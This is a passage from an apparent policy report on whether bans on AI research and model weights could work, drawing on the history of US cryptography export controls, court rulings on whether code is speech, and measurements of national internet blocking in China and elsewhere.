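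It would be more useful for preprint sites to hold papers on sensitive topics until a government reviewer had read them, as *Science* and *Nature* held the bird flu papers. This would catch researchers who want credit for their work and those who don't realise that it is illegal. It would do little to stop someone from posting anonymously on a foreign site.

Removing a paper could still keep its method out of university courses and lawful products, but it would barely hinder a foreign state whose scientists read the paper the day it appeared. Removal could also deprive investigators of evidence. Scher expects some people who defy a ban to publish their results, perhaps for ideological reasons.

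### The secrets nobody heard about

Famous cases make secrecy orders look less effective than they are, because successful orders rarely become public disputes. The Davida and Nicolai orders were dropped amid press coverage, but thousands of others stayed in force. The House Committee on Government Operations counted between roughly 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders in force at any time in the two decades to 1978, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. By 1980 the NSA had only seven left, six of them covering inventions more than 40 years old.

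These figures don't show how much the orders achieved. Some covered inventions by the armed forces or their contractors, who may never have wanted to publish. Others may have hidden something that a foreign laboratory had already discovered.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main principles of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but that did not stop American researchers, beginning with Diffie and Hellman in 1976, from discovering the same principles independently. A ban on AI research would have to prevent independent discovery as well as leaks.

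## The record of American export controls on cryptography

The NSA lost its fight over cryptography papers, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies dominated the world software market in the 1990s. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the government found it could still control products after it had lost control of research. Whitfield Diffie had helped start the fight with his 1976 discovery, and he and Susan Landau both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, whose industry wanted the controls removed. They nevertheless think the controls worked for most of the time they were in force.

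### How the controls worked

After the Second World War the United States ran two systems of export control. The Commerce Department controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, mostly by broad category and destination. The State Department controlled munitions and required a separate licence for each export, naming the product and the customer. Encryption counted as a munition even when it was meant to protect bank records.

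Licences took weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often did not know who its final customers were. Officials could forbid an export they thought militarily unwise without having to consider whether the customer could buy something similar elsewhere.

In practice, officials judged encryption by the length of its key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The same computer would have needed roughly 5,500 years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard.

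The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its strength. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. If it built a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, it had to pay for two products that worked together, and foreign customers would know theirs was the worse one. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that large firms such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus did make separate versions, but many others could not afford to and sold the weak version to everybody.

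The controls loosened in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. In September 1998 the government freed 56-bit products from licensing, though customers by then wanted 128 bits. In January 2000 it largely stopped basing the controls on key length. A company could now export a retail product of any strength to almost any customer after one technical review, and anyone who posted open-source encryption online only had to notify the department. Exports to sanctioned countries remained banned.

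By then the policy had little support. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to lift most of the limits. European governments had learned of an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and they wanted strong encryption to defend against it. The US military was also trying to save money by buying commercial software, which the government's rules had made less secure.

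### PGP and the printed code

In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Americans could legally share it with one another, and Zimmermann maintained that he had given it only to fellow citizens. But the government treated posting software on the internet as an export, and PGP soon spread around the world even though people uploaded it only to American sites.

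US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. Federal prosecutors announced in 1996 that they would not bring charges, and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book from MIT Press influenced the decision. It contained PGP's entire source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book.

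In 1994, the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. Officials told him that the book could be exported freely but the disk needed a licence. Karn sued, as did the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger over their own programs.

PGP is the clearest evidence that the government could not stop a file from spreading, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy failed, because hardly anybody used the program. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from both sides of the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Mitch Kapor, who co-founded a digital rights group that opposed the controls, remembered PGP as "impossibly difficult to use". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's inter-agency committee on encryption, said that commercial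 products threatened intelligence gathering far more than PGP did.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, went further. He thought the agency would gladly have let small developers write whatever they liked if it could have kept every company with more than $10 million in annual revenue out of encryption, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. These recollections date from about 25 years later, and former officials have reason to play down a program they failed to contain. But the recollections are consistent with the controls, which in practice put most of the burden on companies selling to a mass market.

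The cryptography case also fits Goldsmith and Lessig's view that a state can get much of what it wants from friction. Most of the friction came from PGP itself, which was awkward to use, but the export rules discouraged companies from building something easier.

### Clipper

The government also tried to persuade people to buy encryption that it could read. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, much stronger than anything companies could normally export. Federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. Americans could still buy other encryption, so the plan depended on Clipper becoming the normal choice.

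Few people bought the Clipper chip. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep its strong encryption while blocking the government's access, which defeated the purpose of the scheme.

Officials then used the export rules to bargain with companies. In October 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let investigators recover keys. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made no progress could lose them. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on such systems, and it grew to more than 50. But the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997, and American firms argued that foreigners would never buy products that Washington could unlock. Jarvis and Martin conclude that this commercial argument defeated the policy, although Baker told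 them that nobody had looked very closely at whether the argument was true.

The 40-bit limit was a more modest measure than Clipper but had a larger effect on the encryption people used, probably because companies risked prosecution if they ignored the limit but could ignore Clipper without losing anything.

### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls tried to prove them pointless by counting the encryption products that foreigners could buy without American permission. The best-known count, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), lists 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States as of June 1999. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The count drew on a database that some of the researchers had helped to build since 1993, requests posted on specialist mailing lists, trade magazines,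 buyers' guides and web searches. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

The total had risen by 149 since December 1997, though some of the rise came from better searching. Mexico, for example, went from one product to six because the researchers found one company that sold five.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey during a later argument over whether companies should have to build police access into their products. Schneier, a cryptographer, asked readers of his blog and newsletter for suggestions, which produced about 600 products. The team found more in Wikipedia lists, app stores and code repositories. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, this time including the United States. Of these, 546 were foreign, 304 were American, and 15 could not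 be traced to a country. The two surveys' foreign totals are a poor measure of change over time, because neither team claimed to have found everything and very few of the 1999 products appeared in the later list.

Both teams counted products rather than users, so a program with ten users counted as much as a browser with millions. Schneier and colleagues write that American products were the most widely used. Neither team tested quality systematically. Hoffman and colleagues called foreign and American products "comparable" on average after one of the laboratories involved had bought or downloaded a number of foreign ones, but they published no test results. Schneier's team relied on marketing material.

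Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that the administration had first denied that foreign encryption products existed and then, when studies found hundreds, dismissed them as no good. The counts refute the denial but do little to show whether the products were any good.

Schneier and colleagues also cite the 1999 survey as proof that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption worldwide. No count can prove that, because nobody knows how many products or users there would have been without the restrictions. The restrictions may even have increased the number of foreign products by protecting foreign firms from American competition.

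Individual companies are better evidence. Hoffman and colleagues quote what a presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 about Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994 that offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape or Microsoft browsers could give them. It won half of the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, which had offices in Dublin and London, sold a program that passed traffic from a 40-bit American browser through its own 128-bit encryption. A bank that cared about security could therefore legally buy its way around the American limit, while someone shopping from home with the same browser probably didn't know there was one.

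### Weak encryption as the default

That shopper was typical. Bernstein wrote on his blog, cr.yp.to, in 2024 that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s could use nothing stronger than a 512-bit RSA key. RSA, a public-key cipher, needs much longer keys than those described above, and 512 bits was weak even then. Bernstein had fought the controls in court, so he had no motive to exaggerate how well they worked. In a joint 1996 study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department and the NSA also acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

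Many servers still accepted weak "export-grade" encryption in 2015, after the rules that led to it had ended. Engineers had written it into the protocols that protect web traffic in the 1990s so that companies could sell browsers and servers worldwide. In the FREAK attack, which researchers announced in March 2015, someone positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, a bug made the browser accept it, and the attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) puts the cost of breaking a key at about $100.

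Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for exposed servers. On 3 March, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA keys, as did 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web connections and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domain names. A second attack, Logjam, exploited a different export-grade option based on the Diffie-Hellman method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) reports that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the top million accepted this option, and gives two figures for servers with trusted certificates, 3.4% and 4.9%.

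These percentages show how many servers would accept export-grade encryption, which overstates how often it was used, because modern browsers did not request it unless an attacker interfered. Habit also explains some of the persistence. The most common weak value in the Logjam study came from Apache, a popular web server program, whose developers had added it in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the rules. People removed the old options quickly once they had a reason to. Among servers with trusted certificates, the share accepting export-grade RSA fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week and to 1.8% in about a year.

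FREAK and Logjam are good evidence of how deeply the controls had shaped ordinary software. They are also good evidence of harm that officials in the 1990s probably did not expect, much of it to Americans. A week after the FREAK announcement, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade keys.

### Rival verdicts

The Commerce Department declared in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that the controls "achieve the intended purpose". It defined that purpose as restricting exports that would harm national security or foreign policy, which makes the claim nearly circular. The department was also judging the relaxed rules of 2000. In fiscal year 2000 it approved 842 licence applications worth about $1.9 billion and denied nine worth about $3 million, though companies that expected a refusal may not have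 applied.

In the same document, the department admitted that it had trouble detecting encryption sent over the internet or built into other products, and that it could police proprietary software more easily than open-source software. But it noted that companies value encryption enough to pay for it, and that payments can be traced.

Diffie and Landau write that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography and that the policy "succeeded for forty". That success is less impressive than it sounds, because for most of those forty years almost all the buyers were governments and few civilians wanted cryptography. The policy faced its first hard test in the 1990s and collapsed before the decade ended.

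Even then, the export controls were not the only obstacle to encryption. Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of adding it to communication systems and the large investment required before anyone benefited. If the controls had been the main barrier, strong encryption should have become standard soon after 2000. It did spread in online banking and shopping, but Apple and Google did not announce that they would encrypt smartphones by default until September 2014.

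Kehl and colleagues regard the controls as a costly failure. They worked at New America, a think tank, and wrote in 2015 to oppose new demands for police access to encrypted data, so their history is also advocacy. They argue that criminals and hostile governments could get strong foreign encryption while law-abiding people made do with weak American products, and they cite a 1998 projection that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Nobody could check that projection, because the government dropped most of the controls less than two years later. At least some businesses grew quickly in the meantime. Bernstein points out that Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in place.

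Yet Kehl and colleagues accept that the controls let the government delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. They disagree with Diffie and Landau more about the policy's purpose than about what happened. The controls had little chance of keeping strong encryption from terrorists and foreign armies once PGP and foreign products were available, but they did fairly well if the goal was to keep most of the world's messages easy to read for as long as possible. Outsiders cannot judge how much intelligence officials gained, because the NSA has not published a list of what it read.

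Of the four possible results of a ban, the government plainly did not achieve prevention. Its main success was delay, since people who relied on mass-market American software had weak encryption for most of the 1990s, although some would have had it anyway. The controls also added burdens, mainly for American companies that had to apply for licences or maintain two versions of a product. They only partly excluded strong encryption from lawful business, because American firms needed a licence to export it but a German bank could lawfully buy it from Brokat.

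### From encryption to model weights

Encryption software most resembles AI weights in how it can be copied. PGP spread outside the United States even though people had posted it only on American sites, and a model's weights could too. Encryption programs were also as hard to recall as open weights are. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, groups in at least three countries continued with their own versions.

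If the United States stopped its own companies from releasing weights abroad, Chinese developers of open-weight models would be as well placed to take their customers as Brokat was. Officials would again struggle to separate civilian from military uses, because a general-purpose model is at least as hard to classify as an encryption system. Diffie and Landau observe that a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one that protects a top-secret message.

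They also argue that the controls were based on the assumption that software came as a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, and broke down when loose groups of programmers in many countries began to produce it. That assumption still holds for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it holds only until release.

Cryptography is a poor comparison for the production of AI models. Zimmermann could write PGP on his own, and it ran on an ordinary computer, which helps explain why 35 foreign countries had encryption products in 1999. Nobody can train a frontier model alone on an ordinary computer, so the cryptography record gives little reason to think that a ban on training would fail as the export controls did. The record is more relevant to restrictions on models that already exist.

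PGP's source code was short enough to print in a book, but a terabyte of model weights would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, so printing them would not be a practical way around export controls.

The delay of the 1990s is a less encouraging precedent for AI controls than it looks, because encryption protects a message only if the recipient also has compatible software. Someone who had PGP could not write securely to friends who did not, so weak default software held back even people who knew about stronger encryption. A language model is fully useful to one person alone. The NSA could also tolerate a few conversations it couldn't read as long as most traffic stayed readable, but a government worried that a single user could cause a catastrophe cannot tolerate even a few people evading its controls.

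## Court rulings on whether governments may ban code

When Bernstein and Junger sued over the encryption rules in the 1990s, they argued that a computer program is a form of speech. If so, the US government could not restrict programs as freely as it restricts rifles, because the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Judges have been working out the consequences ever since, and any government attempt to stop Americans from sharing AI models would have to overcome the same line of rulings.

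### How strict a test

Even if code is speech, the government may still be able to ban it, but it must justify the ban, and the outcome usually depends on how strict a test judges apply. If a law targets speech because of its message, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show a compelling need and must have chosen the least restrictive way to meet it, and few laws survive. If a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, as a limit on noise at night does, it is content-neutral and judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show that it has an important interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires, and it often wins. If a law regulates something that isn't speech at all, the government needs little more than a rational reason.

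Courts also consider whether a restriction is a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance through a licence requirement or court order instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. The injunction against *The Progressive* was a prior restraint. Judges presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and they may strike down a licensing scheme that gives officials too much discretion even where a flat ban would have been lawful.

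### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his academic paper, the source code, or a set of instructions in English, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld her ruling by two votes to one.

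Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, said that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She gave no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. The government said it was controlling what the software did, not the ideas in it. Fletcher replied that "one drop" of functionality could not remove constitutional protection. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was a building tool, even if academics sometimes shared it to show one another what they had built.

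The licensing rules failed mainly because of their procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher left open the possibility that Congress could restrict encryption code, so a law with precise criteria, short deadlines and judicial review might have survived. The government also chose not to argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation. Such a danger can justify a prior restraint, and a government that feared an AI catastrophe would surely claim it.

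Fletcher's ruling lasted less than five months. That September the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the rules threatened him personally.

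By then a government lawyer had promised that officials would not use the rules against cryptographers doing legitimate research (McCullagh, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, 2003). Patel said Bernstein could return to court if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003). The most famous ruling that code is speech therefore has no legal force, though other judges still cite it.

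Bernstein's lawyers complained that officials kept changing the rules to derail his case. Each time officials loosened the rules, they gave cryptographers more freedom and spared the government a binding ruling against it. McCullagh reports that people credit the lawsuits with forcing the government to scale back its controls, but the software industry was also pressing for looser controls, and nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed.

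Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. A trial judge ruled that source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect. In 2000 an appeals court led by Chief Judge Martin disagreed, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court said the export rules had to pass intermediate scrutiny, but it sent the case back without deciding whether they did.

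Under *Junger v. Daley*, a ban's legality can also depend on whether it would work. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but they required the government to prove that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". If thousands of people abroad already had a model's weights, an American repository could argue that deleting its own copy would achieve nothing.

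### DeCSS

That argument had already failed in another case. Film studios scramble DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, put it on his website. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that break copy protection, and in August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

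Corley's lawyers said an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Judge Kaplan admitted that the possibility troubled him, but he thought that if he refused the order for that reason, people could defeat the law by spreading a forbidden program quickly enough. A judge may uphold a ban while doubting that it will stop anyone, so a government's victory in court is poor evidence that its ban works.

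In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court upheld both parts of the order. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains that the judges treated code as speech when one programmer shares it with another, but held that a programmer's commands to a computer are "never protected". They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it restricted DeCSS for what it could make a computer do. They took a similar view of links, which convey information but also take a user to the program with a click.

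DeCSS kept circulating. Opponents of the ban printed it on T-shirts, rewrote it as a poem and encoded it in a prime number. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected their versions in an online gallery. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against another man who had posted the program, because DeCSS had spread so widely that the scrambling method was probably no longer a trade secret.

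Companies had less room to defy the law. In 2009 Patel, the judge in Bernstein's case, stopped RealNetworks, a large American software company, from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer's hard drive, although anyone could find a free tool for copying films with a few minutes of searching.

### Files for printing guns

The newest appellate ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. The company first fought the State Department over arms export rules and settled, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*. Then, in July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless it stopped giving the files to the state's residents. He also urged its internet providers to stop serving the company, according to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear its case.

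Defense Distributed took the files off its website within days and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards through the autumn. In November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers. Since 2020 the company has offered the files online again, but it turns away people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. New Jersey therefore changed the behaviour of an openly defiant company before any court had decided whether its law was constitutional. The law has much less effect on people who already have the files, and the company says its earlier releases were downloaded millions of times.

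The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey rejected the company's challenge to the law in February 2026. Krause wrote that code can be speech but that nobody may assume it is. Anyone claiming protection must first show that the First Amendment applies, and it does not apply to purely functional code. Under this test, judges should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys, if anything.

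Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while a program can make a machine do something without expressing anything to anyone. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or which of them the law covered, and it had turned down an offer to add those details. The judges did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey may ban them. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted their test in another case. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it calls a conflict with Junger's case. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme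 Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

### Are weights speech?

In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Several civil liberties groups warned that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional, and Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees. His *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that courts protected source code because people read it, and that nobody reads weights. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone with a little programming knowledge can follow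 the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the numbers without running them or analysing them by computer.

He also considers whether weights might be protected as scientific data, since raw seismograph output is just as unreadable. He answers that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something and rarely to describe the world.

Krause's test mostly supports Rozenshtein's position. Weights resemble object code more than source code, and most people who download them want to run the model. But because the test depends on how people use a file, strong evidence of other uses could change the result. Bernstein won his appeal partly because he submitted statements from cryptographers about how they used source code, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. AI researchers could testify that they exchange weights to study how models work and to check one another's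 findings. Such testimony would support sharing weights among researchers more strongly than releasing them to millions of people.

The best reply to Rozenshtein is based on what a model produces. He concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) builds on the same idea. It argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Like *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), it draws on a recent Supreme Court decision about social media companies' editorial choices. Corley's case also offers some support, since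 the judges allowed that a program may be speech to its user if it engages the user's mind, which a chatbot does when the user reads its answer but a program that unscrambles a DVD does not.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject this reply in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no speech right to receive it. That conclusion seems hasty, because readers can learn from a text, and a government can want to keep it from them, even if its source meant nothing by it.

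Rozenshtein's other answer is that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. Fletcher would not have accepted this, since she wrote that Adam Smith's success in explaining economics without equations would not justify censoring economists who use them. Cloud access also doesn't help if the government restricts hosted models too, as it did in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. That order is now the subject of a lawsuit.

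Whether a ban was legal would depend largely on the government's reason for it. If officials banned a model because it could break into computer systems, they could cite Corley's case to argue that they were regulating what the software does. If they banned Chinese models for repeating Beijing's opinions, they would be targeting a message, as did a law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1965. That law made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

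A licensing scheme for open models could face First Amendment problems even if weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They would still class limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as a prior restraint. Scher helped to draft MIRI's treaty, so he has no motive to exaggerate the obstacles. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the licensing office the narrow criteria, deadlines and judicial review that the encryption rules lacked.

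### Limits on training

A limit on the size of a training run raises a weaker free-speech claim than a ban on publishing weights does. Fletcher contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, an example the Supreme Court had used. A newspaper needs a permit to build a printing plant, and a hostile official could abuse that power, but the law covers all builders and gives officials few chances to censor anyone. A compute threshold would similarly apply whatever the model might later output, and could cover a model that predicts protein shapes as well as a chatbot. Training also consists of commands to chips, and the judges in Corley's case did not regard such commands as speech. A ban on publishing weights, by contrast, takes effect when one person tries to give something to another.

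AI companies could still argue that a cap unfairly singles them out. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used, because it singled out the press. Developers could say that a cap aimed only at them is more like that tax than like a building permit. Their case would be stronger if the government also told them which data to use or what opinions a model should express. A flat cap would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if the government had good evidence of danger, though none of these rulings involved such a cap.

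The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would face much more difficulty. Mark and Scher write that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". American constitutional law therefore gives a government another reason to focus on chips and data centres.

These rulings bind only American governments, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the lower federal courts in its region until the Supreme Court takes up the question. China's government would not have to pass any of these tests to forbid its companies to publish weights. If it let them publish, an American judge could not stop them. Norway prosecuted Johansen for his part in DeCSS, and its courts acquitted him twice in 2003, while an American court order still barred Corley from linking to the program.

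## Measurements and field experiments on national internet blocking

China, Russia and Iran block foreign websites nationwide without having to satisfy American-style free-speech tests, so their record is the best evidence of how much internet controls can achieve when courts are no obstacle. Most of this evidence concerns news, social media and messaging, which makes it more useful for understanding how people reach online services than how they obtain large files such as model weights.

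### How a national filter handles a request

When someone in China enters the name of a blocked website, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory. Filtering equipment at the edge of the country's network can read this request because it usually travels unencrypted. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the equipment lets the request through but also sends back a false address. The false answer usually arrives first because the equipment is closer than the real directory, and the browser accepts it. The address often belongs to an unrelated company such as Facebook or Dropbox, so the user sees a puzzling error. Iran's filter instead sends people to a page announcing the block.

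A state can also have routers discard all traffic bound for the address, which is crude because many unrelated sites may share it.

The filter can still block a site after the browser has connected to the right address. Most web traffic is encrypted, but the browser's opening message usually includes the site's name in readable form so that a server hosting many sites can return the right one. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes how the Chinese equipment compares this name with a blocklist. If it finds a match, it ends the connection by sending forged messages to both computers. For some sites, it then discards further traffic between the two for up to 350 seconds.

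VPNs and similar tools hide the destination, so the filter has to classify traffic by its appearance. In November 2021 China began blocking one family of these tools in real time. These tools scrambled everything from the first byte, whereas an ordinary encrypted connection opens with a recognisable message. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the filter's rules by sending test messages between their own computers in China and the United States and recording which connections failed. The filter allowed any connection that opened with something familiar, such as readable text or the standard opening of a web connection, and blocked the rest, so it could block a tool without identifying it.

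None of these methods shows which file someone is downloading, so a filter still has to block a whole model repository or leave it open.

### Blocking the wrong things

To find out what China blocks, Hoang and colleagues sent address lookups from the United States to two computers in China that they had set up not to answer, so any answer came from the filter. Between April and December 2020 they tested 534 million domain names and found that 311,000 were blocked.

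China had apparently blocked about 41,000 domains by accident. A rule against torproject.org, the site of a privacy tool, also blocked mentorproject.org, because the second name contains the first. Another rule blocked part of the University of Colorado's computer science site, including course pages, when the pandemic had forced many students to study remotely.

The mistakes also spread beyond China. The filter answers lookups both entering and leaving the country, and foreign directory services had stored some of its false answers. Hoang and colleagues found incorrect entries for 77,000 blocked domains in public directory services, including Google's and Cloudflare's.

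China later fixed much of the accidental blocking. Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion names between February 2022 and September 2023 and found that the filter no longer used the careless rules. They also found 943,000 registered domains on the blocklist for unencrypted web traffic but only 55,000 on the list for encrypted traffic, which takes more work to inspect. A government with such a system could easily add a few model repositories to the shorter list.

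Counts of blocked domains are a poor measure of how much access people lose. Hoang and colleagues grouped the names blocked in China by the rules that blocked them, and only 1.3% of the resulting 138,700 domains were among the world's 100,000 most popular. Measurements from abroad also miss some blocking. About 1,000 domains triggered the encrypted-traffic filter only when the request came from inside China.

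The rules against scrambled traffic carried a greater risk of error. From July to September 2022, Wu and colleagues applied a copy of the rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, without blocking anything. The rules would have blocked 9.7 million of them, or about 0.6%. Nearly all of those probably had nothing to do with evading censorship, since few people on an American campus need tools for that.

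When forbidden traffic is rare, a filter with an error rate of even 0.6% can block far more legitimate connections than forbidden ones. Suppose one connection in 1,000 comes from a forbidden tool and the filter catches all of them. Out of a million connections, it would correctly block 1,000 and wrongly block about 6,000.

China seems to have limited the damage by applying the rules sparingly. It used them only on traffic to certain data centres where people rent servers, and blocked only about 26% of the connections there that broke the rules. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million foreign addresses and found that 98% were unaffected. The blocking ended in March 2023, according to Wu's slides for a later talk on the research.

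Any attempt to find decentralised training by its traffic, as Barnett suggests, would run into the same problem, because secret training projects would be very rare among the backups, video streams and business data that move between data centres. But a training run lasts for weeks, so investigators could gather evidence before acting, while a filter has to decide about a connection within moments.

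### Blocks people ignore and blocks they resent

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an 18-month experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave randomly chosen students a free tool for reaching blocked sites and left a control group with the ordinary censored internet. For four months they also gave some of the students with the tool small incentives to visit Western news sites. They could see which foreign sites the students with the tool visited.

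Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked news sites. Most of the students didn't want the information the government was censoring. Price was not the main obstacle, since such tools already cost between $0 and $25 a month before the experiment.

Students who had received the incentives kept reading foreign news after the incentives stopped, and by the end of the experiment about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They had apparently undervalued uncensored news because they had never used it. What they learned spread only a little. If a student read about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

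Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied people who were already using Instagram when China suddenly blocked it on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 posts from that September and October that users had tagged with locations in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it.

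So about 53% were still posting, and they must have been using a VPN or something similar, because the block was complete. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th in China's iPhone download rankings overnight. Many of the new VPN users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some began reading banned political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who learned to get around one block could then get around the others.

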